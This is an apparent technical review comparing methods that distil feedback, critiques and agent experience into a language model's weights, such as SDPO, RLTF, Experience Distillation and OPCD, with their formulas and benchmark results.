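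In SDPO, the teacher scores an existing answer instead of generating its own. Generating an answer is slow because each token depends on the one before it, but the model can process all the positions of an existing answer at once, so scoring adds little time to each training step. The teacher also doesn't need to produce a correct solution. It only has to assign the wrong steps a lower probability with the feedback than without it.

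### The calculation at one token

In the running example, the student and the teacher disagree about the token that follows `range(1, n`. SDPO's advantage for a token, which determines whether training makes it more or less likely, is

A(token) = log [P_teacher(token) / P_student(token)].

The table compares this with GRPO when one of four attempts passes the tests and this attempt is one of the failures.

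| Next token | Student | Teacher | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus sign (written by the student) | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.50 | −0.25 |
| Closing bracket (not written) | 0.1 | 0.8 | +2.08 | none |

GRPO assigns the whole function an advantage of −0.25, which would be zero if all four attempts had failed. SDPO's advantages are near zero wherever the teacher's and student's predictions agree, so most of the function stays as it was. SDPO also assigns an advantage to the bracket, although the student never wrote it.

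Averaging the advantages gives the two KL divergences mentioned earlier. KL(student‖teacher) weights them by the student's probabilities and reverses the sign:

0.9 × 1.50 − 0.1 × 2.08 ≈ 1.15.

KL(teacher‖student) weights them by the teacher's probabilities:

0.2 × (−1.50) + 0.8 × 2.08 ≈ 1.36.

The units are nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Both values are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, but when it can't, minimizing each one leads to a different compromise. Suppose the teacher gives each of two fixes a probability of 0.5. A student that always uses the first fix has a KL(student‖teacher) of only 0.69, but its KL(teacher‖student) is infinite because it gives the second fix no probability. Minimizing KL(student‖teacher) therefore rewards committing to an output that the teacher gives high probability, whereas the reverse order rewards covering everything the teacher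 might do.

The order also affects how quickly the student can learn something it almost never does. The model converts each token's raw score into a probability. At the running example's token, the gradient on the plus sign's score is about 0.32 with the student first and 0.70 with the teacher first. If the student had given the bracket a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the gradient would be about 0.008 with the student first and 0.80 with the teacher first. Training with the student first would nearly stall at that token, even though the student and teacher would disagree more.

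The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a compromise that compares each distribution with the average of the two. Cui and colleagues note that its standard form never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, which helps keep training stable. Here the divergence is about 0.28. Hübotter and colleagues put the student first in their main programming experiments and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence for science questions.

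### What SDPO's results depend on

The main programming test used Qwen3-8B and 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6. The model scored 27.9% before training. After 80 training steps, it scored 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Feedback during training came from half of each problem's tests, and the scores came from the full set. Because the model was trained and scored on the same problems, the results show how well it learned to solve those problems and are weak evidence about new ones.

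Hübotter and colleagues also fine-tuned the student on successful answers written by the initial self-teacher, which is close to Scheurer and colleagues' recipe. This reached 42.7% and required twice as many generated answers per step, since both the student and the teacher had to write answers. In another version, they averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer so that every token received the same number, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so the information in the feedback helped on its own, but it did worse than full SDPO, which also locates the mistake.

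They then varied what the teacher could see. The table shows the teacher's accuracy before training and the student's after up to 60 steps. "Solution" means a successful attempt by the student at the same problem.

| In the teacher's context | Teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Test output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Solution | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Test output and solution | 42.5% | 48.3% |
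| Both, plus the student's attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Test output alone brought the student to about the level that GRPO reached in 80 steps. Much of SDPO's lead therefore came from combining error messages with a worked solution, so the critique does not account for all of it. Adding the student's own attempt made the teacher worse. The teacher tended to stay close to that attempt and got the same test output in 30% of cases, compared with 10% without the attempt.

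Feedback can also consist only of a solution. On four science subjects and a test of using software tools, SDPO gave the teacher a successful attempt whenever there was one. Across Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct, another open model, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO averaged 66.6%, though GRPO scored higher in biology with both models.

SDPO's lead over GRPO also depended on model size. It was large with the bigger Qwen3 models and slight with the smaller ones, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. A weak model makes poor use of feedback in its context, so its judgments as a teacher are unreliable. Mixing in GRPO's advantages helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8B one.

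The last ingredient is a teacher that changes slowly. If the teacher always uses the student's newest weights, an error in one update can affect the targets for the next. Hübotter and colleagues therefore keep a separate copy of the weights, θ′, and after each step they set

θ′ ← 0.99 θ′ + 0.01 θ.

After 100 steps, the original weights still make up about 37% of the slow teacher. The best score within 90 steps was 49.3% with the slow teacher and 36.1% with a teacher that used the newest weights. Training with the latter eventually broke down. Training with a teacher frozen at its original weights reached 48.8%, so most of the benefit came from preventing the teacher from changing rapidly. A slow teacher can still improve, and the student ended up well above the teacher's initial accuracy.

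### Learning from second attempts and critiques

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also trains the model on revised answers, but uses a score to decide how much the model learns from each one. The paper focuses on critiques that are available during training but not when the model is used. Simply applying reinforcement learning to the whole conversation of answer, critique and second answer can teach the model to respond well to critiques without improving its first answers.

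In RLTF-SD, the first of two methods, the model answers a request, a larger model writes a critique, and the model answers again. Training then adjusts the probability of the second answer given only the original request. The advantage is the second answer's score minus the average score of the first answers.

Suppose that one of four first attempts is right, and that all four second attempts are right after the critique. GRPO would subtract the average reward of the second attempts, which is 1, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing, even though the critique had fixed every wrong answer. Subtracting the average reward of the first attempts, 0.25, instead gives each second attempt an advantage of +0.75.

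Another problem is that the second answers come from a model that has seen the critique. An exact calculation would multiply each answer by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. This ratio compounds with each token, so if each of 100 tokens were only 5% less likely without the critique, it would be about 0.006. The ratios vary so much between answers that Song and colleagues leave them out and accept some bias. In their tests, the versions that used the ratios were less stable, even with the ratios capped. Fine-tuning only on correct revisions also did worse than RLTF-SD, since it leaves out revisions that are still wrong.

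Their second method, RLTF-FM, trains the model to predict the critique. It adds the loss

−log P(critique | request, answer)

to ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts. The model never receives a corrected answer from this loss, so it is less obvious why it should help. Song and colleagues argue that rewards teach very little when success is rare. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, it takes on the order of 1,000 attempts to get a reliable signal, whereas every failed attempt comes with a critique full of tokens to predict. The trained model can also criticize its own drafts in use, and its answers improved for a few rounds before levelling off.

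The table shows the accuracy of first answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with no critique in its context. The first three tests are puzzles, and MATH500 contains competition math problems. The MATH500 scores come from models trained on a separate dataset, DeepMath.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
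| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

On two of the puzzles, reinforcement learning over both attempts improved first answers no more than ordinary GRPO did. On Binary Matrix it improved them more, so learning to use critiques can sometimes carry over to first answers. RLTF-SD did better than RLTF-FM on creative writing. RLTF-SD did worse when Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence indicating only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques was useful.

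SDPO gives each token its own training signal and doesn't need a second answer. But its loss contains no score, so if misleading feedback makes the teacher wrong, nothing in the loss corrects the error. RLTF-SD scores each revision and can learn to avoid bad ones, but it has to generate the revision and gives every token in it the same advantage.

SDPO and RLTF-FM did less well in a comparison by another group. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 maths problems and tested it on eight maths, science and general reasoning benchmarks. SDPO averaged 38.8% and RLTF-FM 39.1%, both slightly below GRPO's 39.6%. Several differences could explain this. The tests used new problems, some in other subjects, while SDPO's lead on LiveCodeBench came from repeated practice on the test problems. Li and colleagues also started from a base model without instruction training, which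 may be worse at using feedback. In Song and colleagues' own results, RLTF-FM's advantage was much smaller on maths than on puzzles.

Li and colleagues' own method averaged 46.3%. It uses feedback only when every attempt at a problem fails, a case in which GRPO provides no training signal. The model then tries again with a critique inserted into its reasoning to help it find a correct answer, and an automatic checker marks each new attempt as right or wrong. If some succeed, GRPO compares them with the ones that failed. If all succeed, a separate loss contrasts them with the earlier failures. The model being trained still has the critique in its context during these updates, whereas SDPO's student does not.

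### Learning from what users write next

Ordinary conversations have no automatic checker, but users often complain or ask for changes. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply SDPO to these conversations. They divide each one into groups of three: the conversation so far, the model's answer and the user's next message. The teacher's prompt includes that next message, with the instruction "Use this to guide your answer to the user prompt." The teacher then rescores the model's original answer.

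In one example, a user asks for an email draft to be made more formal and professional, and the advantages become strongly negative for words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just". In another, the user responds to an email draft by asking for 27 × 4. The advantages stay close to zero throughout the email because the question gives no reason to change it. Developers therefore don't have to label which messages contain feedback.

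The main experiment used about 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a collection weighted towards conversations with signs of feedback. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the student models learned from other models' mistakes instead of their own. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, along with those from a second run on randomly chosen conversations.

| Test | Before training | Conversations with feedback | Random conversations |
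|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The improvements are modest, but they come from conversations that nobody had scored or corrected for training. Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, rising from 37.9 to 46.1, but lost 1.2 points on maths and coding. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. Fine-tuning this way makes every logged answer more likely, including the many that users complained about, whereas SDPO can make parts of an answer less likely.

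The same method can adapt a model to one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries. After 50 interactions, the trained model's summaries beat the original Qwen3-4B's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 interactions, more than 95%. The trained model matched and sometimes outperformed a model that was given a full description of the user's preferences in context. But Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the summaries, so real users might notice a smaller difference.

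A user's next message can also be a new request rather than a correction. Someone who asks for a formal version may have been happy with the casual draft and now need one for a different reader. The teacher sees only the message, so training can still make the casual wording less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO does not distinguish between harmless and malicious feedback. A user who repeatedly rewards evasive or unsafe answers could make the model more likely to give them.

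## How much of the benefit remains once the text is removed?

Three scores on the same test show how well distillation preserves the effect of a text: the model's score before training, its score with the text in context, and its score after training with the text removed. The **retained gain** is the share of the improvement that survives:

retained gain = (trained score − starting score) / (score with text in context − starting score).

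The retained gain is the share of the text's benefit that the trained model keeps without the text. It is 0% if training changed nothing and 100% if the trained model matches the model that still has the text, but it can be negative or exceed 100%. Snell and colleagues' scores on ten language tasks give a retained gain of about 75%. The measure is unreliable when the text helped only slightly, because a one-point change in the trained model's score then changes the percentage a lot.

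### Experience from 749 software tasks

In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to a model that learns from its own attempts. They gave it 749 software tasks, each with a problem description and the code to repair. The model had up to ten consecutive attempts at each task. Its earlier attempts stayed in the context, along with error messages, test results and notices that a fix had passed or failed. The record for one task averaged about 60 turns and 82,000 tokens.

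The model solved 5.3% of the tasks without the records and 76.4% with the matching record in its context. After distillation it solved 51.4% without them:

(51.4 − 5.3) / (76.4 − 5.3) = 46.1 / 71.1 = 64.8%.

Fine-tuning directly on the same records brought the model to only 8.0%, a retained gain of 3.8%.

The test used the same 749 tasks that had produced the records. Gou and colleagues kept only records that ended in an accepted fix after at least one rejection, so with the record in context, the model could look up a repair that had already worked. The 64.8% mostly measures how well the weights hold solutions to known tasks and is weak evidence about what the model learned for other tasks.

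### One decision at a time

The obvious way to distill a record is to let a teacher attempt the task again with the record in its context, and then train the student on the new attempt. But every new attempt means running the software again, which can be slow or expensive. Gou and colleagues wanted to use only the attempts they already had. Their method, Experience Distillation, works through each record one step at a time:

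1. The teacher reads a condensed version of the whole record, including how the later attempts turned out.
2. It also reads the history up to some step t and writes what it would do next, with an instruction to reason at length.
3. Training makes the student more likely to write that decision when it has only the history up to step t.
4. Nobody carries out the decision. The method returns to the recorded action and its real result, and moves on to the next step.

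If hₜ is the history and a′ₜ the teacher's decision, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log πθ(a′ₜ | hₜ), with a′ₜ sampled from the teacher.

Direct fine-tuning has the same form but uses the recorded action in place of a′ₜ, which probably explains why it fails. If a record contains five rejected fixes and one accepted fix, fine-tuning makes all six more likely. The model also produced the accepted fix with five rejections in its context, and those won't be there on a first attempt. Experience Distillation pairs even the first step of the record with the decision of a model whose context shows what eventually worked.

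In a scene from *Detective*, one of the text-adventure games in the experiments, the player stands outdoors with a dead end to the east and a street to the west. A model trained with GRPO proposed checking the dead end first. The distilled model rejected the dead end and planned a route to the mayor's house that avoided a restaurant because it had "died there in previous attempts", even though those attempts were no longer in its context.

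Across six such games, the average score was 18.5 at the start, 45.6 with the records in context and 43.8 after distillation, so distillation kept 93.4% of the gain. Direct fine-tuning scored 17.8, slightly below the starting model. The gain may have been easier to retain in the games because there was much less to learn. Their records held about 0.5 million tokens, compared with 61.7 million for the software tasks. The two experiments also used different models.

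The retained gain depends on how much the teacher writes. On the software tasks, it was 31.8% with one set of teacher decisions per recorded attempt and 64.8% with sixteen. It also depends on how many tries the model gets. When one success in ten tries was enough, the starting model solved 31.9% of the tasks, the model with the records 86.4% and the distilled model 80.9%, a retained gain of about 90%. The distilled model could thus find most of the repairs, but less reliably than a model with the record in context.

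Gou and colleagues also let the teacher continue for several steps in an imagined game, with a language model inventing the game's responses. In one case the model rejected the command "dance" but still awarded ten points for it, so the teacher tried singing next. Across five games, the average retained gain was 83.8% when the teacher made one decision and 57.3% when it made two with one invented response between them.

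Gains can build up over repeated cycles. In another experiment on six games, each cycle collected four attempts per game, distilled them and cleared the text. The next cycle then started from the new weights. The average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0 after five cycles, again on the games the model had practised.

On 494 software tasks absent from the records, distillation raised the success rate from 4.62% to 8.84%, a gain of 4.2 points, compared with 46.1 on the practised tasks. The improvement was about the same for unfamiliar repositories as for familiar ones, so the model seems to have learned some general working habits, but most of what it learned was specific to the practised tasks.

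### When the trained model beats the text

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports retained gains above 100%. Its method, OPCD, distills general lessons instead of records of particular tasks. A model works through up to 30 problems and writes short lessons after each one, without seeing correct answers. The lessons go into the context of a teacher with fixed weights. The student then attempts other problems without the lessons, and the teacher rescores its answers, much as in SDPO.

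The table shows accuracy on new problems of the same kind. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target on a small grid, and in Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes. The third results column comes from ordinary context distillation, where the teacher writes the training answers. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Task | Start | Lessons in context | Teacher-sampled | OPCD | Retained gain, OPCD |
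|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% | 114% |
| Frozen Lake | 6.3% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 38.3% | 127% |
| Maths | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% | 148% |

A student can do better than the text it learned from. Ye and colleagues point out that the student also saw training problems that the original model had not. The lessons came from at most 30 problems, while the student practised on 50 batches of 128. A model with the lessons in context starts each problem with the same weights and has to work out again how the lessons apply, which it will do well on some problems and badly on others. During training, each correction changes weights that the student uses for every problem, so what the teacher works out on one problem can help the student on another where the teacher would have missed it.

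The exact size of the trained models' lead is uncertain. On Sokoban it is seven of 128 test games, and Ye and colleagues saved the model every two training steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy, which favours the trained models. But the lead also appears in other settings and is sometimes larger. When they distilled a prompt optimized for medical questions into Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 76.3%, compared with 66.4% for the same prompt in context.

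*Memento No More* (2025) describes a similar result with human feedback. An expert watched an agent work and wrote hints for the steps it got wrong. Training then distilled the hints into the agent's weights before the next round. After three rounds, the agent outperformed agents that had the hints for the correct task in their prompts.

These results are compatible with Gou and colleagues' 64.8% because the texts contained different kinds of information. A record with an accepted fix nearly supplies the answer to one task, so the trained model has to remember many specific details to do as well without it. With a list of general lessons, the model still has to work out most of the answer itself, and practice can improve how it uses the lessons. Ye and colleagues also found that the form of the text matters. Putting complete solutions to earlier maths problems in the context lowered Qwen3-8B's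 accuracy on new problems from 75.1% to 70.5%, while the extracted lessons raised it to 77.4%.

Lessons written by one model do not always help another. Ye and colleagues placed lessons written by Qwen3-8B in the contexts of two smaller models (1.7 and 4 billion weights) and found that the lessons could make them worse at maths. Both smaller models improved when the 8B model read the lessons and acted as their teacher. A small model may misapply advice that a larger one can use, and it doesn't have to interpret the advice when it learns from a teacher that has read it. However, the 8B model is better at maths even without the lessons, so some of the improvement may come from having a stronger teacher.

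### Who should write the training answers?

OPCD beat teacher-sampled distillation on all three tasks above, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. But when Gou and colleagues tried a student-sampled variant on two games, the retained gain fell from 96.7% to 9.1% on *Balances* and from 98.4% to 0.4% on *Detective*.

Their explanation is that a student without the record rarely makes the decisions that the record would have prompted. The teacher comments only on what the student does, so it seldom corrects the student where the lesson applies. After this training, the model also switched back and forth between actions before choosing one. For example, in the opening scene of *Detective*, the player receives a paper with an instruction to read it. The model alternated between taking the paper and reading it, repeating "wait" many times, and then chose to take it.

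If a solution needs five unusual decisions in a row and the student makes each one with a probability of 0.1, it reaches the fifth decision in only 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, of its attempts. But the teacher can correct the first decision from the start, and once the student makes that one regularly, it will regularly reach the second. Student-sampled training should therefore still work, but slowly and in order. Putting the student first in the KL divergence slows it further because the gradient nearly vanishes for tokens that the student almost never chooses.

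In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction with invented facts such as "Sne's coach is Cour". The answers were 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens long. With teacher-sampled training, the model quickly learned answers of all four lengths. With student-sampled training, it started to learn shorter answers earlier, and the 32-token answers still lagged behind the others when training ended.

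They also sorted maths problems by how often the student solved them in 128 tries, and trained three models on 100 problems from each group. On problems the student already solved more than 60% of the time, student-sampled training kept much of the improvement and beat teacher-sampled training. This advantage disappeared on harder problems. On problems it had never solved, the student barely improved with student-sampled training but learned a good deal from teacher-written answers. The same difference appeared on 100 unsolved problems not in the training set.

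This explains Ye and colleagues' maths result, where the student began at 75%. It fits their two games less well, because the student started below 10% on both and still did slightly better with its own attempts. The likely reason is that the games are tiny. The Frozen Lake grid is three squares by three, and a game lasts at most five rounds, so even a poor player often reaches the positions where the lessons matter. Gou and colleagues' games ran for up to 100 steps.

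### Tasks that contradict what the model already does

Ye and colleagues and Gou and colleagues both paired student sampling with one order of the KL divergence and teacher sampling with the other, so they changed two things at once. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, varied them separately. In 1,200 training runs on two small models, they tried every combination of answer source, KL order and five speeds at which the teacher follows the student. The hidden text was a worked solution to each training problem, and the tests used new problems.

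Three of the five tasks were ordinary, such as chemistry questions and calls to software tools. The other two contradicted something the model had already learned. In one, all arithmetic was in base nine, so 7 + 5 = 13. In the other, compass directions were rotated 90 degrees, so moving north meant moving east. The prompts didn't include either rule.

On the contradictory tasks, teacher-sampled training raised the median improvement by about 8 points for both models. On the ordinary tasks, it added 0.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2 for Ministral 3 3B, though Qwen learned chemistry slightly better from its own answers. The pattern held for both orders of the KL divergence, so the sampling itself matters.

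The compass task gives the clearest comparison because it has an ordinary version with the same questions. The table shows Qwen's improvement in percentage points, using the best teacher speed for each method and the teacher as the first argument of the KL divergence.

| Compass | Accuracy at the start | Teacher-sampled | Student-sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.2% | +61 | +54 |
| Rotated | 1.5% | +88 | +26 |

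This is what Gou and colleagues' explanation predicts. A student that treats north as up writes solutions that go up, and the teacher's corrections apply only along those solutions. But the student still gained 26 points from a score near zero, so it is too strong to say that student-sampled training cannot teach behaviour the model rarely shows. Zuin and colleagues didn't measure how often the student reached the useful states, so their result supports the explanation only indirectly. Hao and colleagues' sorted maths problems are closer to a direct test.

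Ordinary fine-tuning on the worked solutions raised accuracy on the rotated compass even more, by 97 points, but lowered the average on five general benchmarks by 13.1 points, compared with 1.8 points for the teacher-sampled run in the table. Switching between student and teacher sampling barely changed these losses, with a median gap of at most one point on either type of task.

The base-nine task shows another way a student can outperform its original teacher. Even with a base-nine solution in its context, the untrained teacher often slipped back into ordinary arithmetic. Of the calculations that could reveal which base it was using, only 18% were in base nine. A student trained with a frozen teacher ended at 7%. When the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's after each update, the student ended at 89%, because the teacher's targets improved along with the student.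 But on every task, learning eventually got worse as the teacher followed the student more quickly. In Ye and colleagues' Sokoban experiment, the student scored 18.8% with a teacher that always used the student's newest weights, compared with 53.9% with a frozen teacher.

### Feedback as the hidden text

Worked solutions give a teacher more information than most feedback does, so Zuin and colleagues ran a smaller set of experiments in which the teacher's context held a critique of the student's answer. Either GPT-5 mini or the student compared the answer with the worked solution and wrote a few short instructions that pointed out the main error without giving the final answer. Qwen then learned from its own answers, as in SDPO.

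On chemistry, both kinds of critique worked best with a frozen teacher, and the fastest-moving teacher left the model worse than before training. With the student's own critiques and the teacher as the first argument of the KL divergence, the best runs gained roughly 36 points, about as much as the best fine-tuning run. On base-nine arithmetic, the student learned best from its own critiques when the teacher moved at a fifth of the best speed for worked solutions. Slower speeds may work better partly because the critiques change as the student changes, which gives a fast-moving teacher a less stable target.

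GPT-5 mini was dropped as the critic for base-nine arithmetic because it struggled to accept the convention even when given the correct solution, and early runs gained little. So a critic can have the same difficulty as the student when a lesson contradicts what it has already learned.

These runs show that critiques can serve as the hidden text, but they don't settle the dispute over sampling when the text is feedback, because all of them trained on the student's answers. Zuin and colleagues used those answers because, if the teacher writes a new answer after reading a critique, the critique no longer describes the answer that the student trains on. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) adds that changing the teacher's context can alter the size and direction of an update, so a critique that makes the teacher disagree strongly with the student is not necessarily better.

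### Letting the teacher correct the student's mistakes

An agent's training example contains the steps taken so far and the next action, and each part can come from either the teacher or the student model. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) tests all four combinations. The teacher saw guidance on strategies and common mistakes for each kind of task. The table shows Qwen3-8B's success rates on new tasks without that guidance. The four tests involve answering questions with software tools, doing office work, and acting in a simulated household and a simulated online shop.

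| Earlier steps by | Current action by | ToolQA | OfficeBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | 17.2% | 7.0% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Teacher | Teacher | 81.7% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| Student | Teacher | 81.1% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Teacher | Student | 79.8% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| Student | Student | 74.5% | 65.9% | 60.8% | 58.9% |

Across three models, combining the student's earlier steps with the teacher's action gave the best success rate in 10 of 12 cases. Taking both from the student gave the worst rate in all 12, though it was still much better than the untrained model's. The direction of the KL divergence made little difference.

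Gao and colleagues then looked at why. Between 83% and 85% of the student's histories contained an earlier uncorrected mistake, compared with 14% to 19% of the teacher's, so the student's histories gave the teacher far more to correct. But the teacher corrected poorly when it had to continue an action the student had begun. With Qwen3-8B, 80% of the teacher's actions were appropriate when it wrote them from the start, compared with 56% when it had to keep the student's reasoning and the first half of the student's command.

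This helps explain why Experience Distillation works so well. Its histories come from the model's own failed attempts, and the teacher writes each decision from the start. The student-sampled variant removed the teacher-written decisions.

Hao and colleagues apply the same idea within a single answer. Their method finds the part of the student's answer that needs revision, keeps everything before it, and has the teacher rewrite only that part. On eight maths tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 31.8% before training, 42.4% with OPCD, 41.1% when the teacher revised whole answers and 48.0% with their method. In ALFWorld, the corresponding scores were 22.9%, 24.4%, 18.4% and 33.1%. Scores were lower when the teacher continued to the end of the answer than when it stopped after the faulty part, even though the student had more text to learn from.

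The student's own actions can still be useful later in training. With Qwen3-14B, Gao and colleagues found that an equal mixture of all four combinations beat the best single combination by 0.5 to 3.3 points. Final validation scores rose further when they moved most of the fully teacher-written examples to the first half of training and most of the fully student-written ones to the second half. By the second half, the student makes fewer mistakes, so its own attempts are more likely to reach the points where the teacher's corrections are useful.

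## Which generalizes better to cases the feedback did not cover?

The distilled model that Gou and colleagues trained gained far less on unseen software tasks than on those it had practised. But "generalizing" can mean three things, and a method can be good at one and poor at another. A model that has learned the lesson "Don't include n" may draw consequences from it, for instance that a user who wants a list ending in 5 now has to ask for n = 6. It may apply the lesson to new problems of the same kind, such as listing the even numbers below a limit. And it may avoid applying the lesson where it doesn't belong, such as when summing the whole numbers from 1 to n, where the total should include n.

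### Drawing consequences from a lesson

Invented facts make a clean test because a model can't have learned the answers in earlier training. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", then asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Other statements formed syllogisms. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. They also used an existing set of made-up celebrities. The training text gives a name followed by a description, such as the director of a certain film, and the test gives the description and asks for the name.

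For each test, they either fine-tuned the model on the statements or put them all in its context at once. For the largest sets, the context held only an eighth of the documents, which repeated many of the same facts. They counted the model as right if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong options.

On the celebrities, the model was nearly perfect with the text in context but scored close to zero after fine-tuning, well below the 25% expected from guessing among the four names. Fine-tuning had taught it to choose names that came last in training sentences, whatever the description was. The model also did clearly better with the text in context on the syllogisms, and better by a smaller margin on the simple comparisons.

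The likely reason is that fine-tuning makes a particular text more probable. An update that makes "glon" more likely after "femp are more dangerous than" doesn't necessarily change what the model writes after "glon are". When the statement is in context, the model can reverse it while answering the question.

Fine-tuning alone did get some reversals right on one dataset, which copied 110 categories of animals and objects from the real world but replaced the words with nonsense, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". The training text might never state that abmes include gruds, but it mentions related facts about gruds that can lead the model to the same answer. Context was still better overall, but it barely helped on categories for which the training text gave only one fact, and both methods did poorly there.

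The advantage of context also depended on how well the model could use a long, strange text. On some tests, including the syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the facts in context than after fine-tuning. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the larger model's accuracy with the facts in context fell considerably.

They then used context to improve fine-tuning. With the training facts in its context, a model wrote rephrasings, reversals and conclusions that linked one document to another. Fine-tuning on the original facts plus these inferences did about as well as keeping the facts in context on the celebrities, and in many cases better on the nonsense categories. The inferences all followed from the training text, but they put its information in a form that the model could use later.

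The repair was less reliable for procedures, which feedback teaches more often than facts. In a smaller experiment, the model learned an invented operation on formulas that, for example, turns bˣ into xᵇ, and was tested on new combinations of familiar rules. Context did better when there were few examples, while fine-tuning improved steadily as more were added. With eight training examples, adding a short note about the type of formula before each answer helped. But a fixed program wrote these notes, and notes written by a language model did not bring the same benefit.

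In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning did better than in-context learning. They taught 18 open models an artificial language whose "sentences" are strings of digits built by hidden grammar rules, then tested whether each model gave a higher probability to a correct string than to one containing a single error. After fine-tuning on 512 strings, the models did so more than 99% of the time. With up to 32 strings in context, the averages for the model families ranged from 59% to 78%, where guessing gives 50%. Fine-tuning usually led even with equal numbers of strings, although a few models, such as Qwen-2.5-7B, did nearly as well in context.

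They also tested the models on languages with one to five changed grammar rules. The two methods performed about the same, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule.

These results are compatible with Lampinen and colleagues' because the tests measure different kinds of generalization. Extra practice helps with new strings from the same language because they are problems of the same kind. A reversed fact follows logically from the original, so a model with the original in context can deduce it. But an altered grammar rule doesn't follow from anything in the training strings, so a model has little to infer it from, whether the strings are in its context or trained into its weights.

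Ghosh and colleagues' results disagree with those of Mosbach and colleagues, who found in 2023 that fine-tuning generalizes better to unfamiliar natural-language data. Ghosh and colleagues got the same result on that study's data, but note that models may have seen such public datasets before and that it is hard to say how much the "unfamiliar" examples differ from the familiar ones. Other comparisons gave the two methods unequal numbers of examples or stopped fine-tuning after very few passes through the data.

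Both experiments teach facts and rules rather than critiques, so they apply to feedback only indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues' basic method resembles fine-tuning on the sentence "Don't include n" rather than distilling it. Distillation is closer to the repair, because in both a model works out in context what a text implies and training then instills those conclusions. The warning about fine-tuning therefore applies most to consequences of the feedback that the training problems never call for. If every training request asks for the numbers from 1 to n, the student may learn a habit of writing `range(1, n)`, which doesn't help when a user wants to count down towards a limit.

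Keeping the feedback in context doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it to new situations either. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tests whether models follow preferences that users reveal by describing past experiences. Some of its questions concern a new situation where the same reason applies. For example, someone who complained about a noisy restaurant might also want a quiet hotel. Models generally followed these implied preferences less well than the original ones, but a reminder helped. Several models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored higher on implied preferences with a reminder than on the original preferences without one. These models could make the inference but often didn't without a reminder.

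### New problems of the same kind

Very few experiments give the same critiques to a prompt and to a training method and then test both on new tasks. Many studies test only one method, including *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), which has models save feedback as notes and look them up on later, related tasks. After two rounds of feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did at least as well with the notes as when they criticized and rewrote every answer. This shows that stored feedback can help with new tasks, at least in a test of 15 tasks per model, but the study did not compare the notes with a model trained on the feedback.

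In the closest match, *Memento No More*, people wrote the hints and the test tasks were new. The table shows the success rates of an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B.

| What the agent had | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the right tools | 66.1% | 17.2% |
| The same, plus hints for the right kind of task | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| Hints trained into the weights | 97.9% | 90.3% |

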